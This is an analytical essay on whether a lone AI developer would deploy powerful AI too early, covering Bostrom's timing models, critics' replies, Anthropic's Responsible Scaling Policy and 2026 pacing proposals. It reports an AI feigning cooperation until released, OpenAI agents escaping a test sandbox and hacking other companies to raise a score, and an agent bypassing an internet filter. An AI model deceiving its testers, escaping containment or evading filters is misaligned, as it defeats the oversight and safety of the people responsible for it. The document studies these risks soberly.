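For years, AI systems drive trains and cars and control military robots. There are occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic. Investigators blame the systems' poor judgement, engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Those who predicted disaster have repeatedly been wrong. Large industries have come to depend on the technology, and many respected scientists have built careers on it.

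A group of researchers then makes progress on a general AI that can improve itself. They test it in a sandbox, closed off from the outside world, and its behaviour becomes more reassuring as it gets smarter. The field has worked towards general AI for most of a century, and nobody seriously expects it to stop now. After some adjustments the test results are as good as they could be, and the researchers let the system out. It had cooperated only while it was weak, and now it turns against them, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

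Every step in this story could occur with only one developer, including the falling accident rate, the industries, the careers, the decades of effort and the successful tests. Rivals appear only in a remark that people see these fields as key to national competitiveness and military security, which adds pressure but isn't essential to the plot. Bostrom invented the story, so it shows only that such a release is possible, not that it is likely. The researchers' confidence was also partly reasonable, because a safe system would have passed the same tests. But they already expected to go ahead, so they had little reason to ask whether their tests could distinguish a safe system from one that was waiting to act against them.

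### Release under pressure and release by mistake

A developer may release a system under pressure, accepting a risk it knows to be high, or by mistake, because it wrongly believes the risk is low. Critch and Krueger (2020) make a similar distinction in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, where they classify the ways a single team could release an AI system that humanity would not survive. The team might not recognise how powerful the system was, or that it was misaligned, perhaps because the system deceived them. The team might also lose the system through accident or theft, or release it voluntarily out of indifference, malice or confusion.

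Removing every deployment pressure would not prevent all mistakes. A patient developer with the best available tests would still release a system deceptive enough to pass them all. This would be bad luck rather than early deployment if someone who counted all the harms and benefits would have accepted the risk on the same evidence. Waiting would help only if the developer could use the time to improve its tests.

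Pressure can, however, make mistakes more likely. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) distinguish between harm that an AI's creators did not expect and harm that they willingly allow, but argue that indifference makes unexpected harm more likely too. They describe an imaginary company whose automated testing system finds that it can attract users by causing problems that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees object, but changing a profitable strategy never seems convenient. An outside auditor cannot understand the system well enough to prove any wrongdoing, so the company carries on. It could do this without any rivals, as long as it was allowed to continue until someone proved harm.

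The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows the same change in the standard of proof. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that cold weather would stop the rubber seals in the rocket joints from working, and the company at first recommended a delay. According to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*, the launch had already been delayed five times, and NASA officials objected that the engineers couldn't prove the seals would fail. Brian Russell, a program manager at Thiokol, recalls that the engineers were warning of a significant increase in risk, which is much easier to show than certain failure. Their evidence could have justified a delay if NASA had instead been required to show that the launch was safe.

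Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who decided to launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. Pressure on the contractor thus contributed to a mistake by people higher up.

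A lower standard of proof could make a deployed AI system much more likely to be misaligned. Suppose a developer builds 100 systems over time, of which 10 are misaligned. A strict test stops 9 of those but also stops 27 safe systems. It passes 64 systems, one of them misaligned, so a system that passes has a 1.6 per cent chance of being misaligned. A looser test stops only 5 misaligned systems and 9 safe ones. It passes 86 systems, 5 of them misaligned, which raises the chance to 5.8 per cent. A developer eager to deploy will prefer the looser test because it causes fewer delays, and may then sincerely believe that each system it releases has been proved safe.

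If all ten misaligned systems could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, the strict test would catch none of them. Carlsmith argues that even tests designed to detect deception may then reveal little about a system's real objectives, unless developers understand and control those objectives much better than they do now. Gaining that understanding might take years, during which the developer would have to hold back a system that had passed every available test.

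## The view that early deployment by a sole developer would be no mistake

Holding back a system that has passed every available test also has a downside. If the system could cure diseases, people would die of those diseases while its developer kept studying it. Some researchers think these deaths are a good reason to accept risks that others call reckless. They think a sole developer might well deploy quickly, and that most people alive today would be right to want it to.

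### Barnett's case that developers are not in a trap

Matthew Barnett's exchange with Shulman took place under *What if we just…didn't build AGI* (Sharpe, 2025), an essay arguing that AGI is not inevitable. Sharpe suggested that AI developers face a tragedy of the commons, in which each gains by going ahead although all would be better off if everyone stopped. Barnett replied that people would pursue AI eagerly even without competition, because it could bring them much longer lives and extraordinary wealth. They would hold back only if they became convinced that the risk was too high, and ending the race would not settle whether it is.

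Barnett accepts Shulman's point that competition speeds up AI development, but he doubts that the best pace for society is much slower than the present one. He thinks most heads of large technology companies, such as Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, want ordinary profits rather than world power. They would share in the gains if AI went well and die with everyone else if it went very badly, so they already have reason to consider much of what society would. Some pressures also slow AI development. When a government restricts AI, the delay harms the whole world, while the politicians responsible get the credit at home.

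This argument requires a developer's share of the harm to be about as large as its share of the benefits. That is plausible for a disaster that would kill everyone, because a company's leader who hopes for the same long life as other people, and risks the same death, has roughly the same reasons for caution as an average living person. The claim is much weaker for disasters the leader would survive, such as a cyberattack on another country's hospitals. Even when the leader would die too, that personal risk does not reflect the interests of people born later.

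Another common worry is the unilateralist's curse. If many developers can each release a dangerous system alone, the one least worried about the danger will set the risk for everybody. Barnett answers that this does harm only if releasing the system is a bad idea, and that if it is a good idea, the greater problem is that a few fearful people with a veto could block it. A sole developer would avoid the curse because nobody else could release such a system, but a joint project that gave every member a veto could let a few fearful members block a good release.

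Barnett concludes that people who favour faster development mostly think extinction is less likely than his critics do, or care more about the benefits. He calls this an ordinary disagreement over facts and values, and suggests testing his view by checking whether AI companies lobby for limits on everyone. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), he wrote that his ideas about AI risk mostly made him more optimistic and less likely to support heavy regulation. Like Grace, he would expect people to deploy powerful AI even without a race, but he doesn't think that would usually be a mistake.

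### Bostrom's surgery comparison

Barnett does not estimate how much risk the benefits could justify, but Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He writes about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, though he does not sharply distinguish it from AGI. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to build superintelligence are not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die fairly soon.

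Bostrom adopts a person-affecting standpoint, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, since world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching the system has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

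(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. The rule also gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, Bostrom's discounting formula reduces the 40 years to the equivalent of 18 and the 1,400 to about 33. The limit then falls from 97 to 44 per cent, which is still very high, but the 97 per cent figure depends too much on these assumptions to be given much weight.

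Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die at launch. One critic replied online that it would then be acceptable under the rule to kill 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this horrible. The critic added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is worse than this, because the gamble would probably leave nobody alive, while the surviving 3 per cent, or 240 million people, could have descendants.

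Bostrom answered that the rule shows only which choice raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it omits. He also suggested that killing a random selection of people may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The first answer is fair, but the second would help a bystander more than a sole developer, which would itself launch the system, knowing the risk.

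### How long it pays to wait

The 97 per cent rule compares launching now with never launching. A developer without rivals could also wait, so in Bostrom's next model safety work removes a fixed proportion of the risk each year. The drawback of waiting is that about 2.5 per cent of people die each year, a rate that follows from an average remaining life of 40 years.

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. After one year the risk is 45 per cent, so the chance of success has risen from 50 to 55 per cent. This relative gain of 10 per cent is much larger than the 2.5 per cent lost through deaths, so waiting is worthwhile. At a risk of 20 per cent, another year raises the chance of success only from 80 to 82 per cent, a relative gain of 2.5 per cent, so waiting no longer helps much. Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch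 is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. In this example, this is about 19 per cent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays when people value all future years equally:

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
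|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% of it | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% of it | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% of it | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when safety work progresses at an intermediate rate, because there is no reason to wait if it makes no progress, and it is soon finished if progress is very fast.

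A discount rate of 3 per cent lengthens the delay in the second row from 8 months to 2.6 years at a starting risk of 20 per cent, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years at 50 per cent. Discounting makes people more patient here because Bostrom assumes that the disaster would happen at launch and that most of the benefit would come centuries later. In Grace's argument, it made people more reckless because the disaster was decades away. If life after superintelligence were twice as good as life now, the delay would shrink to zero at a starting risk of 20 per cent and to 6.7 years at 50 per cent. For people who are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives, these figures rise again to 1.1 and 8.4 years.

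Bostrom's argument supports quick deployment mainly when the risk is already fairly low, or when more safety work would achieve little. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, launching at once gives the average person 700 expected years of life, while waiting 9.4 years gives about 910. A sole developer that took only the year or two of testing that Shulman predicts would then be launching much too early, even for someone who cared only about people alive today.

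### A short pause before full deployment

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers first have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system and use its abilities in their research. In his illustration, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months and 25 per cent a year for the next year. It then slows to 5 or 10 per cent, and eventually to 2 per cent.

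If such a system existed today with a 20 per cent risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. By then the risk would have fallen to about 10 per cent, and further work would reduce it too slowly to justify the deaths in the meantime. If AGI were ten years away and the developer could get there faster, doing so would usually be best under the model. Bostrom sums up the advice to develop quickly and then pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a 20 per cent starting risk, this means launching 8.7 years earlier than would otherwise happen, after the same 1.3-year pause.

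The advice would suit a sole developer, because nobody could overtake it during the pause. But it depends on the burst of safety progress, and Bostrom chose the rates for that burst as illustrations rather than measuring them. If a system could deceive its testers, as Carlsmith fears, its developer might learn much less from having the finished system than in Bostrom's model. A developer that had hurried to reach AGI would then have given up years of earlier safety work without getting the benefit it expected.

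Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, with the chance of failing each test equal to the system's current risk. The developer launches after good results and waits after bad ones, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In one case this raises the average delay from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another, good results allow earlier launches, so the average delay falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years while the average risk rises from 15 to 17 per cent. Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision, unlike the managers who overruled the *Challenger* engineers despite the evidence.

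### People who are not yet born

The greatest weakness of these calculations is that they leave out everyone who might live later. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a mathematician who credits Bostrom with shaping his own views on AI, finds this especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the far future. He notes that under the models, launching immediately is sometimes the best choice even at a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone.

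Binder's simple 2021 model of AGI deployment risk, which Bostrom cites, shows how much this choice matters. In the model, some other danger may destroy whatever the decision-maker cares about until AGI arrives. Waiting prolongs that danger but allows time to make AGI safer. If b is the yearly risk from the other danger and r is the rate at which safety work reduces AGI risk, the decision-maker should deploy when AGI risk falls to b/(b + r).

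Suppose r is 10 per cent a year. Someone who cares about humanity's survival might put b, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, at 0.1 per cent, and would accept an AGI risk of about 1 per cent. A selfish person with 40 years left faces a 2.5 per cent yearly risk of death, and would accept an AGI risk of 20 per cent. A government that saw a 1 per cent yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war would accept about 9 per cent, even if no other country was building AGI.

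If the AGI risk today is 20 per cent, the selfish person deploys now, and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome. Someone acting for humanity waits 30 years, which raises the chance to 96 per cent. On Bostrom's assumptions about mortality, just over half of the people alive today would have died by then. Whether the selfish person has deployed too early depends on whether harms and benefits to people who don't exist yet should count.

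Even a modest concern for later generations would change Bostrom's results. In the case with a 50 per cent starting risk, if living people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9.4. This would cut the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 per cent, but about two fifths of them would die before the launch instead of one fifth.

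Bostrom has told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting standpoint overall. He considers it one part of a more complicated moral view, worth studying separately, and says he left the interests of future people for later work. In his opinion, governments mostly act for their present citizens anyway, and spend much less on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste than on the needs of people alive now. His critics reply that governments do plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that any politician would be horrified by a future in which everyone lived happily but nobody could have children. Both sides are probably right about governments, which care less about future people than about present ones but are far from the complete indifference that Bostrom's models require.

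Häggström isn't satisfied with the disclaimer and accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He argues that readers will remember the surgery comparison, while Bostrom can say he was only working out what one standpoint implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first. Bostrom concedes that people may well quote the paper carelessly, but the paper states that its calculations do not support any particular policy.

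### Consent, and what people value besides more years

The surgery comparison is also misleading because a heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, while a sole developer would be deciding for eight billion people without their agreement. Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks consent from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition, since requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Bostrom has replied that his analysis could inform the choice whoever makes it, just as a doctor's figures inform a patient.

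Consent is important because no single launch date would suit everyone. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If a tenth of the risk were removed each year, his formula implies that someone with 8 years left should be willing to launch once the risk fell to 54 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it reached 13 per cent. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date, though a young person might reasonably object to facing a higher risk of death for that reason.

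People also want things that life expectancy doesn't measure, such as a future for their children or their country. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people want their grandchildren to be safe while young people want their grandparents to live. Häggström points out that this covers only people who are already alive. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a thousand-year life. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they were already ill. But a developer that overruled people for their own good would need a much stronger justification than a calculation of expected years.

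Other critics object that Bostrom's models leave out some possible outcomes. In the models, everyone lives longer if superintelligence succeeds and everyone dies if it fails. A few people might instead keep the benefits for themselves, or use obedient AI systems to dominate everyone else, which could be worse than death for those they control. These outcomes would be a particular concern with a sole developer, because no rival could offer the same life-extending treatments or resist its power.

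### How much extra wealth is worth

Longer life is only one of the benefits, and economists have also asked how much risk people should accept to become richer. In a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

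An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a life at today's income is worth 10, and each doubling of income adds 1. Ten doublings, which would make everyone about a thousand times richer, raise the value to 20, and people should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. But if the first doubling adds 1 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the ten together add just under 2, and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 17 per cent. Making people another thousand times richer would hardly change that limit.

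Jones also finds that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality. In the second version of the example, doubling the length of life as well would raise the value from 12 to 24 and the limit to 58 per cent. Extra years lose value more slowly than extra spending, because a rich person who gains little from spending more can still enjoy another year. The leaders of a sole developer would mostly be rich already, so greater wealth would be a poor reason for them to risk their lives, and they would be more tempted by the hope of a much longer life.

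The case for early deployment would be weaker if people could get better medicine without it. Bostrom considers what would happen if the death rate fell to that of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as a system capable of AGI existed, but before its full deployment. In one of his scenarios, for a system available today with a 50 per cent risk, this would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3 per cent discount rate, and to nearly 15 years at 1.5 per cent. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, though he does mention that it might come from specialised uses of AGI that do not require full deployment. A sole developer could try this by using its system only for medical research while continuing to test it. That would still be internal deployment, with its own dangers, but the developer could no longer argue that every month of delay would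 cause millions of deaths.

### Pauses that do more harm than good

Bostrom warns that even a well-timed pause could go wrong. If a pause came too early, people might decide that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret projects. A ban that exempted national security could push the work into the armed forces, where fewer outsiders would see it. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance very suddenly when it ended.

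He thinks the safest pause is one in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead. Such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last too long, and a worldwide ban could become permanent because development could not continue anywhere else. A sole developer under a treaty would also have no competitor to end its pause.

A sole developer might never deploy. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. The people in charge might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, because the danger was immediate and the benefits were far off. This could happen even if they were perfectly consistent. Waiting would suit them while they were healthy and had decades left to live, and by the time they were old, a younger group with the same reasons to wait might have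 replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay among several developers, but he worries that a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing, might keep delaying.

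## What developers' conduct in 2026 shows about rivalry

Nobody can observe a sole developer, but the effect of rivalry can be tested on companies that have rivals. If rivalry causes most of their haste, they should lobby for rules that slow everyone down, even while they go as fast as they can. Barnett proposed this as a test of his own view in his 2025 exchange with Shulman. He knew of no such lobbying, and concluded that developers might not want a much slower pace even if they all slowed down together.

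The test relies on lobbying because a company's speed reveals little about what it wants. Suppose a developer values racing against a slow rival at 4, both going slowly at 3, both racing at 2, and going slowly against a fast rival at 0. It will race whatever its rival does, although it would prefer that both slowed down. Another developer, which values both racing at 3 and both going slowly at 2, will also race. Only their attitudes to a common limit would distinguish them.

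### What the letter and the essays asked for

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that became necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, said the other signatories included chief scientists and co-founders from OpenAI and Google. Nearly half of the first day's signatories worked at Anthropic and just under a third at OpenAI.

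The signatories' main worry, as Willison (2026) summarises it, was intense competitive pressure combined with faster progress from automated research. This is close to Shulman's position, and it came from people who build the systems. But signing committed no company to anything. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi supports the request but notes that the signatories asked for ways to coordinate later, not for a change of pace now. Dean Ball, another signatory, explained in a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Limiting an acceleration they expected would be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up progress already under way.

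Some politicians wanted the companies to act without waiting for Washington. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree a pacing framework among themselves immediately. About a week later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
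2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which requires it to give up some secrecy but not to slow down. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step were legally difficult and would need government support. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. He was therefore asking for a slowdown designed so that his company would lose very little ground to its competitors.

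The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier and that his company had been discussing it for weeks. He promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. Musk suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would delay external deployment but leave each company free to use its best system internally, where it could speed up the race.

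ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to hold back a model. If he is right, a company can take the time it needs for safety even when it has rivals. He also had a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, because it would make it harder for Meta to catch up.

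Amodei had the opposite commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. A leader can gain from a rule that preserves the current ranking. That motive cannot explain all the support, since Musk endorsed the idea even though he was behind, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. But endorsing it carried little risk for any of them if they expected governments to refuse. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump did refuse, and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

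These statements still weaken Barnett's argument considerably. He expected no lobbying for a common slowdown, and the heads of the two leading companies have now called for one. Even so, a sincere wish for common limits doesn't prove that a company would go slowly if it had no rivals. Suppose going slowly would cost a company 6 in delayed revenue and reduce the danger from its own systems by an amount worth 4 to it. If a common limit also reduced the danger from its rival's systems by 4, the company would gain 8 in safety for a cost of 6, so it would support the limit. As a sole developer, it would gain only 4 for the same cost, so it would not slow down.

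### What the companies stopped, and for how long

Both leading companies also stopped some of their work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment in July and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August, the company announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026).

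A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent got past an internet filter during a training run on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

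A few days later Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do. Giving up a finished product was a bigger sacrifice than a short pause, but by November OpenAI had released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

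Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in August it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe.

These pauses are evidence against the extreme view that rivalry prevents companies from stopping for even a few weeks. A two-week pause could use up more than a quarter of the median model's lead, and OpenAI accepted that risk after its agents had attacked other companies. It is harder to judge how competition affected the length of the pauses. OpenAI may have restarted in August because it feared falling behind, or because its engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing what further tests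 the engineers would have run with more time.

The pauses are also little evidence of how a company would handle a system that gives no warning. OpenAI's agents caused damage that outsiders could see, and its managers had an obvious fault to correct. A company that pauses only after an incident would release a system like the one in Bostrom's story without pausing.

Anthropic's decisions in November are more informative because the company presented them as demonstrating its principles rather than responding to a new failure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, proposed a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and announced voluntary steps in the same direction. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The Straits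 Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time and that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

The 14-day wait limits one kind of internal deployment. Anthropic could still use the new model for safety research during that time, and its researchers could keep using the previous one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the new figures, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. On what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from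 the point of greatest danger, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

Häggström is right that 84 days would be far too little if the safety work takes years. But the size of the offer doesn't show how long Anthropic would wait without rivals. When competitors are often only weeks behind, a company that would like to wait a year might still offer two weeks. The six-week postponement is better evidence that Anthropic will accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of caution, since it is nearly as long as the median model's lead. It suggests that Anthropic, at least, would go somewhat slower with less competition, but it doesn't show how much slower.

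Developers were still competing. They released a rush of new flagship models in November, two months after the heads of the leading companies agreed to pace frontier development. Sceptics can reasonably see this as proof that the promises were empty, but it is also what Barnett said trapped developers would do while they waited for a common limit.

### What Anthropic promises to do if it has a large lead

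One of these developers, Anthropic, has written down how it would behave with few rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that under earlier versions the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise applied whatever other companies did.

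Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. Version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but wanted to prepare for it, and now makes some of its promises depend on what its competitors do.

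Anthropic's promise about a lead applies if it has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic (2026) later clarified in its online version log that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not the productivity of researchers. This threshold is narrower than AGI as defined here, because a system might greatly speed up AI research but remain poor at other work.

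How long the promise binds Anthropic depends heavily on its competitors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic had an 18-month lead, needed 30 months of work before it could make the strong argument, and considered any lead over six months significant. It would have to wait 12 months, by which time its lead would be down to six months and the promise would lapse, with 18 months of safety work still to do. If a treaty had removed all its competitors, the lead would never run out and Anthropic would have to wait the full 30 months.

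The policy also requires clear evidence about competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold. So the promise might not apply even when a delay would be safe. A treaty with good inspectors would provide the missing evidence.

The later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. It also sets rules for the argument that Shulman expects competitors to make. When the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the danger from other developers' systems. If this argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision, and the company must describe what it has done to encourage regulation.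 A sole developer could not make this argument because there would be no other systems to compare with its own.

In the policy, Anthropic therefore gives rivalry as its reason for accepting more risk, which supports the view that rivalry causes much of the haste. Anthropic may instead have wanted to escape a burdensome promise and used competitors as an excuse. If so, it had little need to keep the promise for the case in which it leads. But that case is unlikely in a close field, and keeping a promise that may never apply is almost no burden.

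It would also be easy to change. The board can revise the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic gave up its earlier promise before it had become a burden to keep. An Anthropic insider who takes significant responsibility for the new version argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. A commenter on the post objected that going from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change, because the old text had set out clearly when Anthropic would pause. Both can be right. A sole developer's promise to wait would be just as open to revision unless someone outside the company could enforce it.

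Even if Anthropic kept its word, its own leaders would decide when to stop waiting. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally judge whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. Outside experts sometimes review the assessment and can publish their criticism, but they have no veto. A company eager to release a model could mistake a fairly weak argument for a strong one, as NASA's managers did with *Challenger*. Having no rivals would remove only one of the reasons a company might do this.

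### Amodei's reasons for not stopping

GPT-4's long lead in 2023 is weak evidence of what a sole developer would do, because OpenAI could not know how long the lead would last. Waiting would also have achieved less at the time. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to show the kinds of deception and misbehaviour that safety researchers now need to study. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk. Shulman predicted that leaders who believed in AGI would want about that much extra time.

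We can learn more about a sole developer from Amodei's objections to a complete stop. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that they couldn't. A treaty that bound every country would address only his worry about authoritarian states. With no rival anywhere, he would still expect great benefits and believe that his company could build AI safely.

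thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say outright whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and presumes that he would not. Barnett would expect the same answer, since he thinks people pursue AI mainly for its benefits. This leaves room for a delay of a year or two, but it makes the length of the delay depend on how soon the developer's leaders felt confident. Investors would also have an interest in how long it lasted. As Karpf notes, Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion as it prepared to sell them shares.

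## How profit and liability set a monopolist's release date

Investors want profits soon, but a developer that releases a dangerous system may have to pay for the damage. A monopolist that cared only about money would weigh the profits against its likely liability. Choi and colleagues found that two competing firms can rush each other into releasing untested systems. They also modeled a single firm and derived exact conditions under which it would release too early, and others under which it would wait too long.

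### A firm with three choices

As in the two-firm version, the firm can release its system in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. The system is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns the firm a profit of 1 in each period and gives its customers a benefit of C on top of what they pay. An unsafe system does damage D in the period of its release, and the firm then withdraws it. The firm is liable for L of that damage.

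The tests never condemn a safe system, but they catch an unsafe one only with probability β. The last quantity, δ, is the weight of the second period compared with the first. The firm's expected payoffs are:

- deploying at once: (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL
- testing first: δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]
- never deploying: 0

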